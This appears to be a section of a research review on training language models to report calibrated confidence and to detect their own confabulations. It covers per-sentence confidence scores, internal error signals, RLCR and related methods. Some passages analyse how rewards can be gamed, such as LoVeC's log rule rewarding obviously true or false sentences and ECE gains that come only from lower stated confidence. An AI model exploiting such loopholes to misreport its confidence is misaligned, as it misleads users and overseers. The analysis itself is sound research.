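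Long answers add the problem that one response may contain both solid and doubtful claims. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, have the model write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A second model checks each sentence against supporting evidence and gives it a factuality score, which is then rescaled to a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. With the confidences $c_i$ on the same scale, the main part of the reward is, apart from scaling, the average over the $n$ sentences of the log rule:

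$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f_i\ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].$$

Confidence scores after each sentence read less naturally than hedges, but a program can use them to delete or highlight doubtful sentences. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that their method for producing these scores is 20 times faster than estimating confidence by generating many answers and checking whether they agree.

The analysis of the log rule suggests a weakness in this design. When the model writes the sentences as well as the scores, a certainly false sentence scored 0 earns as much as a certainly true one scored 10, and both earn more than an honest 5 on a sentence that is as likely to be true as false. This part of the reward therefore encourages the model to write sentences that are obviously true or obviously false. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues add further rewards for informativeness and format, which have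 to provide the protection against empty or false text.

Their other training method avoids the problem by keeping the text the same, much as Rewarding Doubt does. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. Both responses contain the same sentences, but the preferred one has the checker's scores and the other has random incorrect scores, so the model can only learn to change the numbers. The method treats a score that is off by one the same as a score that is off by nine, so it teaches the model less about the size of an error than the log rule does.

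Both methods give each sentence only one score. If a sentence joins a well-known fact to a doubtful date, the reader can't tell from a score of 7 which of the two to check. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose to score sentences because scoring each claim would require an extra step to split the text into claims.

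## Confabulations the model does not recognise as errors

Training can lower a model's confidence in invented answers only if the model processes them differently from answers it remembers.

### What the psychiatric analogy claims

A symptom is ego-dystonic if it conflicts with what a person wants or how they see themselves. Someone who checks the stove twenty times before leaving home often knows the checking is excessive and wants it to stop. A symptom is ego-syntonic if it fits the person's goals and self-image. Many personality disorders are ego-syntonic, which makes them hard to treat. A person with narcissistic personality disorder, for example, may see nothing wrong with their behaviour and so have little reason to change it.

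Under the analogy, a language model processes an invented answer the same way as a remembered one, so nothing prompts a hedge or a correction. This doesn't imply that the model has experiences. It can produce a false dissertation title with no internal sign of error and still not feel that the title is right, or feel anything at all. The analogy also fails for treatment, because a patient can refuse therapy, while training changes a model's weights regardless of what the model writes about its answers. The obstacle for a model is a lack of information, since no reward can teach it to be confident in one answer and doubtful about another if it can't tell the two apart.

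The confabulation analogy can be read as a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that no signal inside the model distinguishes invention from recall. The weak claim is that such a signal exists but has little influence on what the model writes. Training can help by connecting this signal to the model's stated confidence, but only if the weak claim is true, because under the strong claim there is no signal to use.

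In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, IvY (2026) makes the strong claim that invention and retrieval are "indistinguishable by any internal mechanism accessible during inference". *Incentives or Ontology?* took a similar position. The post offers little support for the claim. Its argument came out of exchanges between two Claude models, and nobody outside the project has reviewed it. The accompanying experiment consisted of only five questions, all about the model itself, and none tested whether a model processes a remembered fact differently from an invented one.

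### Evidence for an internal signal

The weak claim has a longer research record. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, summarises the early work. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities for their answers matched their accuracy reasonably well when the answer options were in a suitable format, and that fine-tuning could teach a model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) gave models the same question with either a correct or a hallucinated answer, and found that their internal states differed. Because the experiment supplied the answers, it shows that a model can react to a falsehood it reads, but not that it registers one as it writes.

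Lindsey describes a later case study of the mechanism, in which the part of a model that registers whether a name is familiar appeared to work separately from the parts that retrieve facts associated with the name. If so, a model could register a politician's name as familiar, suppress its tendency to say "I don't know", and then have no birthday to retrieve.

The Gemma 3 4B study described earlier is a direct example of the weak claim. A classifier reading the model's activations had a much higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered questions then closed most of the gap.

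### Errors that look like recall

A single AUROC averages over all of a model's errors, so it can hide a group that the signal misses entirely. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a group by sorting errors according to how the model produced them.

Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete, each with a fact about a named subject, and checked the completions against Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later parts of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on what the model associates with that name. They called an error "associated" if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

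If the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the error is associated, because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The same association gives the right answer to some other questions about him. If the model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a name it has little information about, the error is unassociated.

The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The first two rows of the table show classifiers trained on the model's internal states, and the third shows the probability the model gave to its answer. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 means chance performance.

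| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| State just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Unassociated errors were easy to detect. When little information about the subject reaches the point where the model writes its answer, the internal states for different subjects stay fairly similar, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. The internal states for associated errors vary from subject to subject, as they do for correct answers, and the two groups largely overlap.

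The strong claim is therefore false for the 84% of LLaMA's errors that are unassociated, and close to true for the 16% that are associated. Associated errors matter more in practice than that 16% suggests, because they make up a larger share of errors about well-known subjects. They were about 1% of LLaMA's errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and about 29% on those with the most. A user who asks mainly about famous people and places will get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them will be hard to detect from inside the model.

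Part of this result follows from the sorting method, which defines associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers in one respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that the resemblance also appears when they disturb other parts of the computation. A score of 0.69 is well above chance, so a weak signal remains, and a better classifier might find a signal that this one missed.

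The same study tested how well refusal training could use these signals by fine-tuning LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was thus no more likely to decline a question that had produced an associated error than one it could answer. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

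### High-belief errors

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, approached the problem through confidence. They call a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds the average confidence in its correct answers on the same dataset. The neutral term is high-belief error. They measured confidence in several ways, four of which appear in the table:

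- token probability, the average probability the model gave to each token of its answer;
- agreement among sampled answers;
- P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct;
- stated confidence.

The last four columns show the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA that counted as high-belief under each measure.

| Model | Wrong answers | Token probability | Agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
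|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |

The two large models make fewer errors than the small ones, but a larger share of their errors are high-belief when belief is measured by agreement or P(True), and a smaller share when it is measured by stated confidence. As a share of all questions, high-belief errors are rarer in the large Qwen model than in the small one on every measure. But by agreement, they made up 5.8% of responses from the 8B Llama model and 9.2% from the 70B model, so a larger model will not necessarily give fewer confident wrong answers.

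Under this definition, a measure that contains no information about correctness can still produce a large share of high-belief errors. Suppose a model states 95% for nine answers in ten and 60% for the tenth, regardless of whether they are right. Its correct answers average 91.5%, and 90% of its errors are above that average, so they count as high-belief. Mistral's 91.8% may mean little more than that it states high confidence for nearly every answer.

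Some of these errors evidently look certain by one measure but doubtful by another. Xu and colleagues converted three of the measures (token probability, agreement and P(True)) to rankings and averaged them. In every model, the averaged ranking gave a lower high-belief share, between 13% and 23%, than any of the three rankings alone.

High-belief errors were harder to remove than other errors. When prompted to answer "I don't know" if it had any doubt, Llama 3.1 8B declined 23.5% of the questions where it had made high-belief errors and 51.6% of those where it had made other errors. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 questions, replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". When refusals made up half of the training set, the model declined 72.7% of the questions with high-belief errors and 91.3% of those with other errors. It also declined 56.9% of all questions, which implies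 that it refused nearly half of those it had previously answered correctly.

That last figure makes the result more hopeful than Cheang's. The trained Llama model refused high-belief errors considerably more often than correct answers, even though those errors had above-average confidence by definition. The model apparently learned to use a signal that the confidence measure did not capture. Training also caused a very large loss of correct answers.

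Asking the model to reconsider was less effective. Xu and colleagues showed models their own answers and asked them to reply "I insist" only if they believed the answer was completely accurate. The models gave this reply more often for high-belief errors than for other errors. This is largely to be expected, because a model that gives an answer a high probability the first time will probably do so again when the prompt adds only a request to reflect.

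Some of these errors seem to come from similar facts in the training data. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on 30,271 questions about fictional entities, all with correct answers. It still produced 206 high-belief errors. On average, each error had 27 similar training questions that shared a single answer, which the model had apparently carried over. After the researchers removed the similar examples and retrained the model, high-belief errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of responses. When they added false answers to the training data, high-belief errors rose faster if the false answers agreed with one another. Both results fit Cheang's account, in which a strong pattern in the training data can produce a wrong answer in the same way as a right one.

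### Words put in the model's mouth

Even if models can't always detect a false answer, they might detect an answer they didn't produce. Lindsey tested this on Anthropic's Claude models using a prefill, which is text a developer writes into the model's side of a conversation as though the model had produced it.

Lindsey gave models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it was an accident. Next, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that represents bread and added it to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. In one case, it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, then admitted that the explanation was strange.

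The control conditions suggest that the model was consulting its earlier state. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, neither adding the pattern for a different word nor adding the right pattern after the reply had the same effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. Lindsey describes introspective abilities of this kind as highly unreliable, and the procedure puts models in a situation they never encounter in normal use.

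This experiment comes closest to the ego-syntonic analogy. The model seems to check whether its earlier activations pointed towards the word, rather than whether the word is true. An invented birthday would probably pass this check, since the model's own activations produced the date. This is an inference, because Lindsey did not test factual answers, but it suggests that asking a model "Did you mean to say that?" is a poor way to find confabulations.

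### The best confidence without a signal

In the evidence so far, the signal catches many errors but misses others. The mathematics of the Brier score shows what ideal training could achieve with such a signal.

Let $s$ stand for everything about an answer that the model can detect, and let $a(s)$ be the share of correct answers among those with the same $s$. The stated confidence $q$ can depend only on $s$, because the model has nothing else to go on. With $v$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

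$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q(s)-v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(q(s)-a(s))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(s)\,(1-a(s))\big].$$

The first part is zero when $q(s)=a(s)$, so the best confidence to state is the average accuracy among answers the model can't tell apart. The second part doesn't depend on $q$, so only more information or better answers can reduce it, not a better way of rewarding confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and 40 of them carry an internal warning signal. All the wrong answers are confabulations.

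| | Right | Wrong | Best stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signal | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Warning signal | 10 | 30 | 25% |

If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it withholds the 40 answers in the second row. This removes 30 of the 36 confabulations but also 10 of the 64 right answers. Of the 60 answers that remain, 54 are right, so the stated confidence of 90% is accurate. The other six are confabulations, which the model also states with 90% confidence.

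No threshold can remove those six answers and keep the rest, because any threshold up to 90% lets all 60 through and any higher one lets none through. Under the abstention reward described earlier, the model should answer if the penalty for an error is less than nine times the reward for a right answer, and abstain if it is more.

Before any abstention, the example has an expected calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.84, but it would also contain high-belief errors by Xu's definition. The right answers have an average confidence of about 80%, so the six confabulations at 90% exceed the threshold. They make up 17% of all the errors, which is within the 13% to 23% that Xu and colleagues found with their combined measure. A model can therefore have this share of high-belief errors even when it states its confidence as well as its information allows.

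### Missing knowledge and failed recall

A confabulation can arise in at least two ways, which the example does not distinguish. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but fail to retrieve it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, posted in October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues separate the two cases by asking the question again in different ways.

They reworded each question up to 30 times without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and the randomness of the sampling. If the model answered any version correctly, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from research on people, who often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. If the model never answered correctly and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. This is narrower than completion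 confabulation as defined earlier, because the error must persist through every rewording. If the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once, they counted the response as expressed uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The figures below are from tests with ten rewordings. For the second row, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

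| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The invitation moved most of the persistent errors into the last column, which supports the weak claim. For nearly all the questions that these models could never answer, some version of the prompt led the model to express doubt, even though its usual reply showed none. However, the test is easy to pass, because a single "I don't know" changes the category. A model that occasionally said "I don't know" regardless of the question would produce the same shift.

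The category of semantic illusions probably includes too many questions. For the median question in it, only 17% of rewordings led to a right answer from Gemma, and 13% from Llama. Some of these right answers could be lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly will succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts about 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more likely, which rules out hints but not luck. They describe their confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of inaccessible knowledge, but the rate would exclude facts that the model lacks and occasionally guesses.

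Even so, the categories predict which errors existing methods can fix. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 4% of the confabulations. They gave their highest scores to responses in which the model already expressed doubt, where detection was least needed. They missed half of the confabulations that persisted even when the model was allowed to answer "I don't know".

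Uncertainty signals taken from the model's internal states were the best at finding confabulations, and signals in its wording were the worst, since a confident confabulation contains no words of doubt. This result fits Cheang's finding that internal states show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. Confabulations may be the same as unassociated errors, and semantic illusions the same as associated ones, but nobody has applied both tests to the same answers.

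Whether the model lacks a fact or fails to recall it affects how a developer should use training. If the fact is missing, the best the model can do on its own is state low confidence or abstain. But when recall fails, abstaining gives up an answer that rewording the question or sampling again may recover. In the Toledo District example, the model sometimes answers correctly, so training it to say "I don't know" would hide a fact it partly knows.

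### Checks from outside the model

An outside check can separate right answers from confabulations when the model is equally confident in both. In the 100-answer example, suppose a search tool flags four of the six remaining confabulations and wrongly flags three of the 54 right answers. If the model withholds all seven, it gives 53 answers, 51 of them right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, which no change to the stated confidence could have achieved.

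Retrieval gives the model relevant documents before it answers. These can also supply the missing fact, and they can contradict a confident answer as easily as a doubtful one. Xu and colleagues gave models 20 passages for each TriviaQA question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 88.2%, its high-belief errors fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of responses, and its other errors fell from 21.5% to 6.9%. Retrieval reduced both kinds of error by about two-thirds, whereas refusal training and self-reflection had worked less well on high-belief errors than on others.

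Kim and colleagues found a smaller benefit for persistent confabulations. Methods that bring in external knowledge corrected only about 20% of those they flagged, though this was far more than any other approach. The figure is lower than Xu's partly because these are the hardest errors, which remain after every rewording. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacks the fact the model needs. They also found that these methods apply external knowledge at similar rates to all types of error, including those that rewording would have fixed.

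Another option is to check answers against other models. Xu and colleagues accepted an answer from Llama 3.1 8B only if at least one of three other models gave the same answer. High-belief errors fell by 41% and other errors by 65%, while the share of questions answered correctly dropped from 69.3% to 58.8%. Requiring all three to agree removed 84% of the high-belief errors but left only 31.1% of questions answered correctly. The smaller reduction in high-belief errors under the first rule suggests that models share some of the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned the same associations from similar text.

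A program placed outside a model doesn't necessarily bring in outside information. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that blocks an answer when its support is too weak. The support score averages three quantities between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers ($A$), stability when the program rewords the question ($P$), and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents ($C$). The gate blocks an answer if

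$$S = 1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55 .$$

In ten questions, two documents contradicted each other and the correct response was to abstain. The gate let through answers to seven of them from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models had picked one document and repeated its answer consistently, so all three quantities were fairly high. With the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26), $S$ is about 0.54, just under the limit. The gate measured how consistently a model repeated an answer and whether a document contained it, but neither shows which document is right.

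With no documents, the gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers to 100 other questions. The test counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that were true, which makes this result less impressive. On the contradictory documents, simply telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better than the gate. With that instruction, both models declined all ten questions, though each also declined one of ten questions that the documents did answer.

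## Whether the training carries over to new questions and tasks

A developer can't train a model on every question users will ask, so the training is useful only if its effects carry over to new ones. The subject may be new, as when a model trained on trivia gets medical questions. The model may also be asked about its confidence in a different way. For example, a model that learned to write a percentage after each answer may have to say which of two questions it is more likely to get right. The setting may change too, as when the model works in another language, writes long answers, or uses tools such as a search engine. Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for questions, tasks or formats unlike those used in training.

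The five studies in this section all tested models on new subject matter, and one also tested a new way of asking questions. All five used short answers that a program or a second model could mark, and they don't show whether the training carries over to other languages, long answers or work with tools.

### RLCR on other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 (a sample of competition mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They then repeated the experiment with 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection, and tested that model on HotpotQA and the four non-mathematics datasets.

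In the table, "classifier" means a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right from the question and that model's response. "Home" is the kind of question used in training, and "away" is the average over the other datasets.

| Trained on | Training | Home AUROC | Home ECE | Away accuracy | Away AUROC | Away ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
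| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only, plus classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only, plus classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
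| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | Warm-up, then RLCR | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Correctness-only training made calibration on unfamiliar datasets worse than it had been before any training, whereas RLCR roughly halved the calibration error. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR also kept nearly all of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The classifier was almost as good as RLCR on HotpotQA and better than plain RLCR on mathematics, but its AUROC dropped to 0.58 and 0.55 on unfamiliar datasets.

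Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might carry over better. The model writes about its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal representations to produce an answer and to judge it. The written step explains only part of the benefit. When the model skipped it, ECE on the six datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 for correctness-only training.

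Training on mathematics carried over less well, with an away AUROC of 0.60. The supervised warm-up seems to help, but with the prompt that mostly eliminated the stray numbers described earlier, the away AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Some of the apparent gain probably came from stray numbers that were easy to recognise as wrong.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The table shows results for the model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR, and the last column gives the ECE for correctness-only training.

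| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

On GPQA the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so the model may have been unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, where completion confabulation is most likely, it did only slightly better and was much too confident. On CommonsenseQA it wasn't confident enough. It got 91% of the answers right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30, and most of the error must come from doubting correct answers.

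CommonsenseQA is also the only dataset where correctness-only training has the better ECE, which Damani and colleagues call a spurious correlation. That model outputs a confidence between 85% and 100% for nearly every answer, and about 91% of its answers on this dataset happen to be right. Its AUROC on the dataset is 0.50, which is chance level.

Another of their tests needs no answer key. When a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in different answers should add up to no more than 1. They sampled several answers per question and added up the average confidence in each distinct one. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on the unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes highly confident in contradictory answers.

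The improvement appeared in more than one model. When trained on HotpotQA and tested on other datasets, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20 with RLCR, compared with 0.53 and 0.48 with correctness-only training. Qwen3-8B had 0.71 and 0.17 with RLCR, compared with 0.62 and 0.29. All the RLCR models received the same instructions in testing as in training, so these experiments didn't test whether the improvement carries over to new ways of asking.

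### How lower confidence improves ECE

Training can improve ECE without making a model better at detecting its errors. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. With an accuracy of 46% and a constant confidence of 95%, the ECE is 0.49. If training lowers the constant to 50%, the ECE falls to 0.04, but a user still can't tell which answers to distrust. Most models are badly overconfident before this training, so almost any training that lowers their confidence will improve their ECE.

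If the RLCR model had stated 50% confidence after every answer in the six datasets it wasn't trained on, the published accuracies imply that its average ECE would have been 0.23. The ECE would have been 0.41 on CommonsenseQA, 0.38 on SimpleQA and 0.05 on MATH-500, for example. The model's actual average was 0.21, so the case that RLCR carries over from HotpotQA depends almost entirely on its AUROC of 0.68, not its ECE.

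A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of exactly $0.5^2 = 0.25$, however many of its answers are right, so a trained model that scores above 0.25 would have done better to write 50% every time. On datasets they were not trained on, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model scores 0.21 and the mathematics-trained one scores 0.28, worse than the constant 50%. The mathematics-trained version with the warm-up does slightly better than the constant, at 0.24.

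### RL-ARC and a second set of RLCR runs

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, started from the complaint that RLCR still leaves models overconfident on unfamiliar questions and costs some accuracy. Their method has the model write two numbers: its confidence $r$ that the reasoning is sound and its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. With $v$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

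$$R = v - (q-v)^2 - \begin{cases} 0.4\,(q-r)^2 & \text{if } v=1,\\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if } v=0. \end{cases}$$

The model loses points if the answer is right but the two numbers disagree, or if the answer is wrong and the model expressed confidence in its reasoning. Training doesn't grade the reasoning itself, so the only signal for $r$ is whether the final answer is correct.

The extra terms move the best confidence to state. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, setting the derivatives of the expected reward with respect to $q$ and $r$ to zero gives

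$$q = \frac{p}{1+\dfrac{0.06\,p(1-p)}{0.4\,p+0.15\,(1-p)}} .$$

This is below $p$ whenever the outcome is uncertain. At $p = 0.5$, the best answer confidence is about 0.47 and the best reasoning confidence is about 0.34. The shift in $q$ is always less than three percentage points, but the reward still favours slight underconfidence, which will look like an improvement on any dataset where the model is too confident.

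Lee and Lee trained models on Big-Math and tested them on six other datasets: HotpotQA, GPQA, SimpleQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real queries from Google users) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference). The table gives averages over those six.

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
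| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR and RL-ARC both cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half but barely changed the AUROC. Neither has a better Brier score than a constant confidence of 50%, which scores 0.25. At the RL-ARC model's accuracies, that constant would also have an average ECE of about 0.15, slightly better than the model's 0.16. Qwen3-8B could already separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones before training. RLCR barely improved this, while RL-ARC improved it slightly, enough to bring the Brier score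 below 0.25. Behavioural calibration, another baseline Lee and Lee ran, had an AUROC of 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 on Qwen3-8B.

On the mathematics problems, RL-ARC did somewhat better than RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, compared with RLCR's 0.58 and 0.76, and it lost less accuracy relative to correctness-only training.

A model can improve its ECE just by stating lower confidence overall, so Lee and Lee ran a control. They randomly shuffled the confidence values that the RL-ARC version of Qwen2.5-7B had written among its answers. On the unfamiliar datasets, the ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19. They correctly conclude that a flatter spread of confidence can't be the only source of the gain. But correctness-only training had an ECE of 0.50, so 0.31 of the 0.34 improvement remains after shuffling, which means that about nine-tenths of it comes from lower confidence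 overall.

Removing the penalties one at a time supports the same conclusion. Training with only the penalty for wrong answers gave the lowest ECE (0.15) and the lowest AUROC (0.53). With only the penalty for right answers, the ECE was 0.21 and the AUROC was 0.55. In theory, the wrong-answer penalty on its own shouldn't affect $q$, because the model can avoid it by writing 0 for $r$ and still reporting $q$ honestly. Instead, the model apparently lowered $r$ and $q$ together.

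In two further comparisons, with a Llama model trained on mathematics and with Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, RL-ARC again had a lower away ECE than RLCR but an identical AUROC. RL-ARC thus modestly improves on RLCR in calibration and accuracy, but there is little evidence that it helps a model detect errors on unfamiliar subjects.

The HotpotQA run also serves as an independent test of RLCR, and the result is mixed. Lee and Lee got an AUROC of 0.57 for RLCR both on HotpotQA and away from it, where Damani and colleagues had 0.69 and 0.68. The choice of test sets doesn't explain the difference. On the five away datasets that both teams used, the averages were:

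| RLCR trained on HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Lee and Lee | 0.57 | 0.22 |

In Lee and Lee's replication, the calibration gain reappeared, but most of the gain in discrimination did not. Lee and Lee sampled eight responses per question instead of 32 and list a learning rate five times higher than the original's for HotpotQA. Their model was also weaker in general, scoring 66% on GSM8K compared with 86% for the original. Any of these differences might explain the missing gain. Until the cause is known, a developer who trains a model with RLCR can expect better-calibrated confidence scores on new subjects but shouldn't count on better detection of errors.

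### Entropy-based targets

A right-or-wrong mark gives a model little information about how uncertain it should have been on any one question. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replaced the mark with a graded target in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*.

They first sampled several answers to each training question and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From these they made a table of how similar each answer is to every other one. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table, scaled to add up to 1, give the von Neumann entropy:

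$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i .$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and $H = 0$. If all $N$ answers are completely different, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and $H = \ln N$. This measure treats two similar answers as partly in agreement, unlike a count of matching answers.

Entropy is not a probability, so they next fitted an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(AH+B)$, to questions with known answers. The curve converts each entropy into the chance that the model is wrong. Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to state an uncertainty $u$ close to this target $u^*$, with the reward

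$$1 - \max(0.05,\ |u-u^*|).$$

The reward stops rising once the model is within five points of the target. As in Rewarding Doubt, the answer was already fixed, so the training could not change it.

The training set held 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the unfamiliar test was GSM8K. For comparison, Jenane and colleagues trained the same model with a Brier reward based on whether its answers were marked right or wrong.

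| Training | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| None, reflects first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy targets | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

An ECE of 0.03 on a new subject is far better than any of RLCR's averages, so it needs scrutiny. A model can get a low ECE on GSM8K without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics with a reward only for correctness had an ECE of 0.05 there because it was sure of everything and got 91% right, but its AUROC was 0.47, which is about chance.

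Jenane and colleagues don't report accuracy on GSM8K, but their table implies an upper limit. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. If the untrained model's ECE of 0.322 came from overconfidence, as is usual, at most 68% of its answers were right. That is plausible for arithmetic problems when the prompt allows only one or two sentences of reasoning. Very high accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain why the result looks good.

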